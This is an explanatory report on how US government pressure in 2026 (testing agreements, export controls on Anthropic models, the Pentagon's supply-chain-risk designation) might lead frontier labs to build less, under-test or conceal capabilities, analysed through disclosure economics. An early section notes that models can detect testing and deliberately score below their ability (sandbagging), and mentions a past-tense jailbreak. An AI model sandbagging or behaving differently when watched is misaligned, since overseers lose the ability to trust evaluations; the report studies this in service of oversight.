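# Government pressure on frontier AI labs and its effect on what they build and disclose

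## What do governments want from frontier AI labs, and how can a lab respond?

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments take a close interest in these models because some of their abilities matter for national security. For example, a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for attackers. During 2026 the US government tested unreleased models, told its military and intelligence agencies to adopt the best models quickly, and imposed controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline.

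State pressure means any demand, threat, order or inducement a government uses to try to change what a lab does with its models. As a side effect, a lab that expects trouble from whatever it reports may have some reason to report less, investigate less, or build something less interesting to the state.

### What a model is, and how a lab tests it

A model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing hardware can run the model or retrain it to behave differently. Most frontier labs keep the weights of their best models private and let customers reach them only over the internet. This lets the lab change the model, monitor its use or switch it off, and much of the dispute between governments and labs is about that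 power.

Labs use training, filters and monitoring as safeguards to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards, and some are very simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes researchers who got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Safeguards usually leave the underlying ability in place, which is why a jailbreak can matter so much to a security agency.

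A lab runs tests called evaluations to find out what a model can do. Some score the model on a fixed set of tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which specialists act as attackers and try to get harmful output from the model. The lab then publishes results from its capability and safety tests in a system card, a document released with the new model.

These tests are less dependable than a crash test or a drug trial. A test may measure the wrong skill. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and in experiments some have scored below their real ability, a pattern called sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team that finds no danger has not shown that the danger is low, especially if it had little time or access. So even an honest lab knows its own model imperfectly, and what it knows depends on how thoroughly it tested. Outsiders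 have difficulty distinguishing ordinary ignorance from deliberate under-testing, in which a lab avoids looking hard for a capability so that it has nothing to disclose.

### Why the lab knows more than anyone outside it

Even if its knowledge is imperfect, a lab knows far more about its models than the government does. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues find that much of this information stays undisclosed. Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct it, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and nearly no one can afford to replicate one independently. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

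Access to the model would close only part of the gap. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of what litigants and investigators can get from AI companies, lists seven sources of asymmetry, including the model and its data. A government with a copy of the weights could still lack most of the rest, which includes the documents that record design decisions, the logs of how people use the system, and the computing power and software tools needed to run serious tests.

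The leading AI companies run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that without mandatory reporting a lab could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that labs report the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of models they use only in-house. It concedes that developers could treat such a list as the most they need to disclose.

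Secrecy at a frontier lab is, by itself, poor evidence that a government caused it. Labs keep information private for ordinary reasons such as trade secrets, competition and model security, though secrecy can also hide bad practice. Labs were also secretive before the disputes of 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index of public transparency on which major developers averaged 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for the downstream impact of their models.

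Governments also know things that labs do not. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "asset gain" for the extra capability a model gets when someone combines it with resources its developer never had, such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities or classified weapons research. A lab that hands over a model to a government cannot test what the model will do with such resources.

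### To watch, to use, to control

The first aim is monitoring, which means testing models, seeing internal results and obtaining data about users. The main civilian tester in the United States is a small centre in the Commerce Department, renamed from CAISI to CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), an announcement from NIST, its parent institute. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model is able to do, including tasks it would normally refuse.

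Governments can also use a lab to watch its users, who tell chatbots a great deal. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts between July and December 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of those cases. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests for January to June 2026. Between the same two periods, requests for other account information rose from 224 to 620, and emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. The counts don't show how much of the increase came from greater government interest and how much from growth in the number of users.

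Second, governments want to use the models for military and intelligence work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, sets the American policy. It directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". They must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which their personnel depend, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. This clause is aimed at the power a lab keeps by holding its own weights. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

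Such use can include surveillance. A model that summarises text in bulk can do the same with records about people, so surveillance is no longer limited by the number of analysts. The White House memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which still allows any surveillance the government regards as authorised and lawful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that nobody has settled whether the lab, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is allowed.

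The third aim is control, which means deciding who gets a model, having it changed or, at the extreme, taking it over. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. These rules require a licence before a technology goes abroad or to a foreign national. According to sources in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down after Amazon reported a jailbreak. Anthropic took both offline entirely. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, dates the directive to three days after Fable 5's launch and notes a disagreement over the supposed flaw. It also says that the question of who may have such models is moving out of open politics.

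These aims overlap. Evidence that a model can break into well-defended networks is a reason to restrict it and also a reason for an intelligence agency to want it. A lab that gives testers access for the sake of safety cannot be sure which office will act on their findings. Co-option means that the state gets a lab's model to serve state purposes, whether by contract, threat, legal order or seizure.

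### What a lab can do about it

A lab under pressure has roughly seven options, and it can combine them, for example by cooperating with one agency while refusing another.

| Response | What the lab does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Build less | Trains a less capable model, or leaves out a skill such as finding software flaws | Very little, since the stronger model does not exist |
| Release a weaker version | Keeps the strongest model in-house and sells one with less ability or tighter safeguards | The weaker model, and perhaps a stated reason |
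| Under-test | Runs fewer or easier tests for a dangerous capability | Possibly a thinner system card |
| Conceal | Knows of a capability and withholds or understates it | Nothing, short of a leak or a discovery by someone else |
| Refuse openly | Rejects a demand and says so | The refusal and the government's reaction |
| Cooperate | Accepts the state's terms, wholly or in part | Usually the fact of an agreement, less often its text |
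| Disclose more | Gives outsiders results or access beyond what it gave before | Published reports, or the names of the testers |

The last three leave a public record, and there was an example of each in 2026. According to a Fudan University analysis, Anthropic openly refused Pentagon contract terms allowing "any lawful use" and insisted on restrictions against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then named the company a supply chain risk, a designation that excludes a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts. A federal court suspended the designation.

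OpenAI cooperated, agreeing to deploy its systems in classified settings. OpenAI says the deal has three red lines and more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's, and that it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer.

Later in the year OpenAI also disclosed more, giving four independent organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) deep access to its internal models and systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports. Depending on the assessment, that access could include source code, training data and conversations with engineers. OpenAI tied the move to commitments it had made under a White House accord. Washington was not the only source of pressure, since OpenAI's agents had breached another company's systems that summer and California had just sued OpenAI.

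A lab's quieter options are harder to document, and their effects differ considerably. Building less or keeping a strong model off the market may well make the world safer, whatever the lab's motive. Under-testing and concealment leave the dangerous capability in existence and remove the warning that testing and disclosure would provide.

### Telling the state and telling the public

Capability disclosure means telling someone outside the lab what a model can do. The recipient matters because government pressure can lead a lab to tell the state more and the public less at the same time.

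It makes sense for labs to disclose some information publicly and share the rest privately, since instructions for exploiting a model's weaknesses should not be public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul as pairing public transparency with further detail for trusted parties, such as a developer's home government. American practice in 2026 has leaned heavily towards private disclosure. Executive Order 14409, signed in June, sets up a voluntary review in which agencies may examine certain models for up to 30 days before the lab releases them to other trusted partners. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes the order's terms, which make that access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The detailed framework is unpublished, and only the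 participating companies know what it contains, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre, had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Under such an arrangement, a lab could disclose everything to the government without the public learning any of it.

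Labs also disclose to more than one government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British government's testers until American officials had reviewed them. CAISI, the American civilian tester, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget by the Associated Press's figures, so on the civilian side the request gives the first review to the tester with less funding.

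Cooperation also has a downside for the lab. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says companies that join the voluntary review may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results. It also says the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### The claim, and what would count as evidence

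The claim at issue is that state pressure gives frontier labs a reason to build or release less capable models, test them less, or conceal capabilities they think dangerous, and that labs act on that reason often enough to change which models exist or how much governments and the public know about them.

Fear of a government may give a lab an incentive that it doesn't act on. Customers pay for stronger models and a rival may release one first, so commercial motives could easily outweigh that fear.

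Direct evidence for the claim would be an internal document, court filing or whistleblower's account showing that staff dropped a test or withheld a result because of what officials might do with it. The next best evidence would be timing. If labs within a government's reach shortened the dangerous-capability sections of their system cards after a clash with it, while comparable labs elsewhere did not, pressure would be a likely cause. Studies of companies in other industries that fear their own governments are weaker evidence, because few of those companies have to run experiments to find out what their own products can do.

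The claim would be weaker if labs kept releasing stronger models and publishing test results in as much detail after a clash with the government as before, or if they told the government more without telling the public less. Repeated outside tests that found nothing important missing from a lab's disclosures would also count against it.

A lab that withholds a model may be following its own rules rather than responding to government pressure. Many labs have published frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, once a model crosses a danger threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model had crossed one. Concealment, by contrast, leaves no trace when it succeeds, so finding no sign of it is only weak evidence that it did not happen.

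## Why would state pressure give a lab a reason to hide or limit what its models can do?

Within days of the US government placing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote that the order gave labs "a reason to downplay or hide the capabilities of their models". He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who had written, "OpenAI now just needs to sandbag the next model release". Patel reasoned that an unimpressive release would escape export controls and let OpenAI take Anthropic's customers. He added that OpenAI's staff would have to stop hyping the model online, and he wasn't sure they could. Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether Patel was joking.

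Readers who commented on the essay extended the argument from labs underreporting what their models can do to labs not testing them enough in the first place. In a similar exchange, a sceptic objected that labs must have known any government would eventually take an interest in very powerful AI, and that they had been open about their work anyway.

Theunissen's opinion piece *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI* extended the claim to the whole industry. Anthropic had kept customer data for 30 days to catch jailbreaks and had let outsiders test its safeguards at length. Theunissen argued that this openness increased the company's exposure, and that other labs would conclude they should build in private and publish little.

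These were predictions, and nobody making them offered evidence that a lab had behaved this way. But economists have studied the underlying problem for decades in firms that hide things from buyers, competitors and state planners. Their models help show when the incentive exists and what would cancel it.

### Why keeping quiet usually fails

The best-known result in this literature is that a seller who knows a product's quality and cannot lie about it gains nothing by keeping quiet (Grossman 1981, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*). Suppose buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers will assume the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same logic, buyers will take "at least six" to mean exactly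 six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

In what economists call unravelling, the best sellers disclose their quality so that buyers don't take them for average ones. That lowers the average quality of the sellers who stay silent, so the next best disclose too, and this continues until only the worst have no reason to disclose.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses what data to show a buyer or a regulator. The regulator's best attitude is extreme scepticism, and the firm's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom also pointed out that the assumptions are demanding, because the regulator must be able to check both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know".

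Disclosure may also have a cost. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, gives a simple version of a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. Firms' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outsiders value a silent firm at the average quality of all silent firms. If disclosure costs 0.1, only firms above 0.2 disclose, because the silent firms then average 0.1, which is also what a firm at 0.2 would have left after paying to disclose. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no firm discloses. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites another of Verrecchia's results: firms withhold less when their information is more precise. AI evaluations are often imprecise, which gives labs more room to withhold their results.

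A firm can also stay silent because it has nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information when releasing it would change the share price but not future earnings. Smith works through one explanation in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Investors can't tell whether the manager knows anything, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. On the same scale from 0 to 1, if there is a 20% chance that the manager is uninformed, an informed manager will hide any result below about 0.31. If the chance is 50%, the cut-off rises to about 0.41.

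Dye's explanation fits frontier labs well because, when a system card has a gap, outsiders often can't tell whether the lab skipped a test or got an unwelcome result.

### When a strong result is bad news

The firms in these models hide weaknesses because they want to look good. A lab that expects the state to restrict or take over the most capable AI models has a reason to hide its models' strengths instead, at least from officials.

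Even if labs wanted to look less capable, staying silent wouldn't necessarily hide what their models can do. Suppose officials assumed that every silent lab had the most dangerous model possible. Labs with weak models would hurry to prove that they were weak, and labs with middling models would follow. Officials could then infer that the labs still silent had the most capable models.

It is hard for a lab to prove that its model is weak. A seller can show that a box holds at least six apples by taking out six, but to show that it holds no more than six, the seller has to let the buyer search the box. A lab can show that a model is able to break into a network with one successful run, but a failed run proves much less because such tests are unreliable. Labs with weak models therefore can't easily distinguish themselves from a lab with a strong model that keeps quiet, and a government that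 punished all silence would mostly punish harmless companies.

Labs also have to consider customers and investors, who reward the strength that attracts officials. Alfred Wagenhofer modelled this kind of conflict in 1990, and Suijs restates the model. A firm wants the market to value it highly, but an opponent will harm the firm if the opponent believes its value is above a threshold. Wagenhofer's opponent was a competitor, but a government fits the role too.

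Suppose firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the opponent acts against any firm it believes is worth at least 0.8, and its action costs the firm 0.6. In one equilibrium of the model, firms between about 0.43 and 0.8 disclose their value. Firms below 0.43 stay silent because they have little good news to report, and firms above 0.8 stay silent to avoid the opponent's action. The market values all the silent firms at their average, about 0.43. Even the best firm prefers this to disclosing, which would leave it with 0.4 after the opponent acted. The opponent leaves the silent firms alone because their average is well below its threshold. If the action cost firms less, the very best ones might disclose and accept the loss.

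The strongest firms can therefore hide among the weakest ones in the model, but full disclosure is also an equilibrium if everyone expects it and thinks the worst of a silent firm. Suijs shows that any fixed cost of disclosing, however small, rules out this second equilibrium. Labs incur costs when they prepare system cards and support outside testers.

### The lab's choice in numbers

A simpler calculation applies to a single lab that has found a dangerous capability and must decide whether to disclose it. Let *p* be the probability that disclosure brings state control, *L* the lab's loss if it does, and *B* the benefit of disclosing, such as contracts or trust. If the lab conceals the capability, outsiders discover it with probability *q*, and the lab then suffers a loss *F*, which includes the effect of any control the state imposes at that point.

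Disclosure is then worth *B* − *pL* to the lab on average, and concealment is worth −*qF*. Concealment pays when

*pL* − *B* > *qF*.

The table uses invented values, with *L* = 10, *B* = 1 and *F* = 8.

| Chance that disclosure brings control (*p*) | Chance of discovery (*q*) | Net cost of disclosing (*pL* − *B*) | Expected cost of concealing (*qF*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Conceal |
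| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Disclose |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Disclose |

*F* is smaller than *L* because control isn't certain after a discovery either, even though a lab caught hiding something should expect worse treatment than one that disclosed it. A 60% chance of the same control, plus a penalty of 2 for the concealment, comes to 8.

Small changes in these values can reverse the lab's choice. Starting from the first row, the lab switches to disclosure if the chance of discovery rises above 25%, the chance of control falls below 26%, or the benefit of disclosing rises above 1.4. Nobody outside a lab knows these quantities well enough to tell whether disclosure is the better choice for a real company, and the company itself may only be guessing.

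The benefit of disclosure, *B*, also depends on who learns the result. A confidential report to officials might earn the lab some goodwill, so that *B* is 1.5. Reporting would then leave the lab worse off by 1.5, slightly less than the 1.6 from concealment, so the lab would report. If *B* were only 1 for publication, the lab would still keep the result from the public.

A lab may also need to hide a capability only temporarily. If outsiders have a 4% chance of discovering it in any month, their cumulative chance stays below 25% through the seventh month and exceeds it in the eighth. A lab that expects a rival to catch up or a friendlier administration to take office within half a year might decide to hide the capability until then.

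The state may act even if the lab says nothing, so *p* should include only the extra risk that disclosure creates. Smith describes a related model by Darrough and Stoughton (1990), in which an established firm worries that good news will attract a new competitor. If the competitor is likely to enter anyway, the firm has little reason to hide the news from its investors. Similarly, a lab that is sure the government will intervene whatever it reports has little to gain from silence.

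### Stopping below the line

A lab can avoid the choice between disclosure and concealment by never building the capability. Suppose that controls apply only to models above some threshold, and a model above it would earn the lab an extra *G*. A lab that crosses the threshold will either disclose or conceal, whichever is cheaper. In the first row of the table, the cheaper option costs 1.6, so the lab stays below the threshold whenever *G* is less than 1.6.

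With the values in the first row, a lab for which *G* is 1.8 builds the model and conceals what it can do, gaining 0.2. If the government raises the chance of discovery to 0.3, the expected loss is 2.4 from concealing and 2 from disclosing, both more than *G*, so the lab doesn't build the model. If the government instead lowers the chance of control to 0.2, the expected loss from disclosing is only 1, so the lab builds the model and reports it, gaining 0.8.

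Both policies end the concealment, but in this case better detection stops the lab from building the model, while a lower risk of government control lets the lab build it openly. A government that wants nobody to have the capability may prefer better detection, but one that hopes to use the model for its own cyber defence would then have no model to use.

Real thresholds are harder to work around than this one. The US government keeps its threshold for cyber capability secret, so a lab that wanted to stay below it would have to leave a margin. Staying below a threshold may also cost a lab revenue, because dangerous skills are often hard to separate from profitable ones. A lab that wants to sell an excellent programming model will have trouble leaving out the ability to find security flaws. And if the state measures capability with a test, a lab may find it easier to hide the capability by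 lowering the score than to reduce it.

A related reason to build less is what economists call hold-up, where one party has to spend money first and the other can change the terms afterwards. Suppose a lab spends 4 to train a model that will be worth 10 if the lab decides how to sell it. Once the money is spent, officials can insist on terms that leave the lab with 3, and it will accept because 3 is better than nothing. But if the lab sees this coming, it won't train the model, because 3 doesn't cover the cost of 4, even though the model would have been worth 10.

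Investors can make the same calculation on the lab's behalf. In a reaction to the June order collected by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the order might raise doubts that impede venture funding for ever-bigger models. He counted this among its good aspects, though people who favor that investment would consider it a harm.

Hold-up is worst when an investment is useful to only one buyer. A missile maker has few customers besides its government, but a frontier lab sells to millions of people and firms, so it can turn down a government contract and still make money. Those private sales protect the lab less if the state can also block them, for example with export controls.

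### How one result raises the next demand

The calculations so far treat each disclosure as a single event, but labs release new models every few months and deal with the same agencies each time. What officials learn about one model affects what they ask of the lab when it releases the next.

Soviet planners ran into this problem with factories. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* recounts that if a factory met or beat its target, planners raised the target for the following years, so the manager had less reason to work hard now. Raising targets this way gave the ratchet effect its name. Weitzman's *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1979) analysed the manager's choice as a trade-off between higher rewards today and more ambitious targets tomorrow.

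*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) examines why a regulated firm might hide its efficiency, using a model with two periods. The firm knows how efficient it is, but the regulator sees only its costs in the first period and uses them to set its pay in the second. A firm that reveals its true efficiency in the first period will earn no surplus in the second, because the regulator will know exactly how little it has to pay.

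If the firm pretends to be slightly less efficient than it is, it loses very little in the first period, because its costs were already at the level that suited it best. The second-period gain is larger because it grows in direct proportion to the pretence. For example, if the loss is the square of the pretence and the gain is equal to it, a pretence of 0.1 loses the firm 0.01 and gains it 0.1. Laffont and Tirole prove that this temptation prevents any first-period pay scheme from getting firms of every level of efficiency to reveal how efficient they are. They also mention Levi's garment workers who hid inventory so as not to look too productive.

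A lab with a capable model is like the efficient firm in Laffont and Tirole's work on regulation. Once officials have seen one strong result, they know what to test for or ask for next time, so the lab might prefer to look ordinary. The comparison is loose because Laffont and Tirole's regulator pays the firm, whereas most frontier labs depend on private revenue.

In the model, if the regulator can commit in advance to ignoring what it learns, it offers the same terms twice and the effect disappears. Laffont and Tirole assume it can't make that commitment, and their main example of why is that one administration cannot bind the next. A lab that trusts today's officials would still have to think about their successors.

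Competition also weakens the ratchet. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all when there was. A worker with other offers gains from looking productive. Frontier labs have many other customers to impress, but they can't easily switch to another government.

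### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

A government worried about concealment might require labs to report every dangerous capability they find. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 how such a rule can backfire. In their model, a seller decides whether to test a product before selling it, and buyers can't see whether the seller tested it.

When a seller can keep test results private, buyers suspect that a silent seller ran the test and disliked the outcome, so the seller has to test and publish to escape that suspicion. Under a law that forces the seller to reveal any result it has, buyers can take silence to mean that it didn't test. The seller can then safely skip the test, and buyers may end up knowing less than they would without the law.

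Steven Shavell examined the same incentive in 1994. A duty to disclose makes information less valuable to the person who gathers it, because they can no longer keep quiet about unwelcome findings. Shavell saw some benefit in this, since sellers who may hide bad results sometimes spend more on investigating than the information is worth to society. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities differ because much of their value goes to people outside the lab who would otherwise have no warning.

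The earlier numbers show how labs can still have a reason to under-test under a policy that stops concealment. With a 30% chance of discovery, a lab that knows about a dangerous capability will disclose it, at a net loss of 2. Suppose officials go easier on a lab that honestly didn't know, so that it loses 4 rather than 8 if the capability is discovered later. Its expected loss is then 0.3 × 4, or 1.2. If the capability exists, the lab is better off by 0.8 for not having looked. A lab that thinks it has a 50% chance of finding the capability therefore expects to lose 0.4 less by skipping the test.

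The lab has to weigh that saving against the test's other benefits, minus the cost of running it. Safety teams need results to decide where safeguards should go, and engineers need them to improve the model. A lab also can't easily sell a capability it has never measured. So under-testing is most plausible for dangerous skills with few paying customers, such as help with biological weapons, and much less plausible for programming. Officials could also remove the saving by penalizing avoidable ignorance more harshly. In this example, a penalty of about 6.7 for a lab that failed to test would be enough.

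### Other motives, contracts and rivals

The argument so far assumes that a lab acts like a single calculating owner who cares about money. But frontier labs employ many people who joined because they worry about dangerous AI, and some of them would have to keep quiet for a lab to hide a serious danger. Patel doubts that OpenAI's staff could resist praising their own model, and there is more reason to doubt that staff would keep quiet if they thought the public was at risk. In the inequality, such employees raise both the chance of discovery and the harm to the lab if it happens.

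A company may also want the state to know what its models can do. In its statement on the June order, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. A lab that sincerely wants such a process would see a credible warning as a benefit in itself, but it might still hesitate to give one if it thought officials would act on it without that process.

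The benefit of disclosure can be commercial too. A defence ministry won't pay extra for a capability it hasn't heard of, and investors want evidence that a lab is ahead. If these gains brought *B* up to 3 in the first row of the table, the lab would lose nothing on balance by disclosing and would have no reason to hide the capability. The commercial incentive to disclose is strongest for a company that wants government work on the government's terms. A company that objects to some military uses gains less from advertising a military capability.

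Openness can even make intervention less likely. In 2007 Harvey Pitt, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, advised hedge funds to regulate themselves before legislators did it for them (quoted in Suijs and Wielhouwer 2019, a study of disclosure under the threat of regulation). If a lab's candour reassures officials in this way, it lowers *p*. The argument for concealment holds only if officials who learn more are more likely to act against the lab that told them.

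Rivals and business partners limit concealment as well. Amazon, a partner of Anthropic's, reported the jailbreak that led to the June order. A competitor that publishes strong results also shows officials roughly what other leading labs can probably do. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. An outside tester who knows which evaluations a lab has run could have much the same effect, even without seeing the results.

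A lab that stops below a threshold also loses customers to competitors that don't, so *G* is large for any lab that fears losing its market position. *G* would be smaller if the same threshold applied to every serious competitor, including foreign ones.

The sceptic rightly objects that labs were open long before June even though they could foresee state intervention, so the general possibility of intervention was not enough to silence them. But the order may have made labs think that a particular disclosure is more likely to lead to state control. In the example, a rise in that probability from 20% to 30% is enough to make a lab conceal what it would otherwise have disclosed.

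## What happened when Anthropic refused military use of its model for mass surveillance?

Anthropic first clashed seriously with the Trump administration months before the June export controls. The dispute was over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's model, and officials never suggested that Claude was too capable to sell. Two federal courts have since ruled on how the Pentagon treated Anthropic, and they disagree about why the Pentagon acted.

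*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute, based on facts that the two sides mostly accept. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. By January 2026 Claude Gov's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

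### "Any lawful use"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow all lawful uses. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract to buy AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he thought AI had enabled things lawmakers never anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law wouldn't restrain much. He also thought Claude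 might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept these terms.

Two incidents became part of the government's case, and the sides describe both differently. One was a meeting on 4 December. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told officials there that officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. He later wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving military operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond its usage terms, and she read the remark as an offer to make exceptions to those terms.

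In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a Pentagon software vendor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court press articles identifying the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Michael took the question as a sign of hostility because the contract plainly permitted the use. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it. Judge Lin couldn't tell from the evidence whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else.

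### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide Claude on those terms.

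President Trump answered on social media at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

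The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, the next working day. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March.

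### Three legal powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to give priority to orders for national defence. Hegseth threatened to go further and use the Act to force Anthropic to supply its model on terms the company had rejected. He never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the Act allows this.

The first law he did use, 10 U.S.C. 3252, grew out of concern in 2010 about foreign sabotage of military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. To reduce that risk, the Pentagon may keep a supplier out of such systems and tell contractors not to use it as a subcontractor on them. The supplier gets no warning, but officials must find in writing that milder measures aren't reasonably available and tell Congress which ones they considered.

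The second is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its wider definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Suppliers normally get 30 days' notice, but Hegseth declared an urgent national security interest and acted immediately. Challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

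Officials had rarely used either law. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, found one publicly reported case, a 2025 order that barred a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties from intelligence contracts. They knew of no earlier designation of an American company.

### Essential and a risk

Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that the government had contradicted itself within a week. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude because the military needed it, and then Trump wrote, "We don't need it". The Pentagon called Claude an urgent danger but planned to keep using it for up to six months. The Wall Street Journal reported that American strikes on Iran hours after Trump's ban had relied on Anthropic's technology. Judge Lin made the same criticism, also citing Michael's friendly email of 4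 March and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using Mythos in sensitive work.

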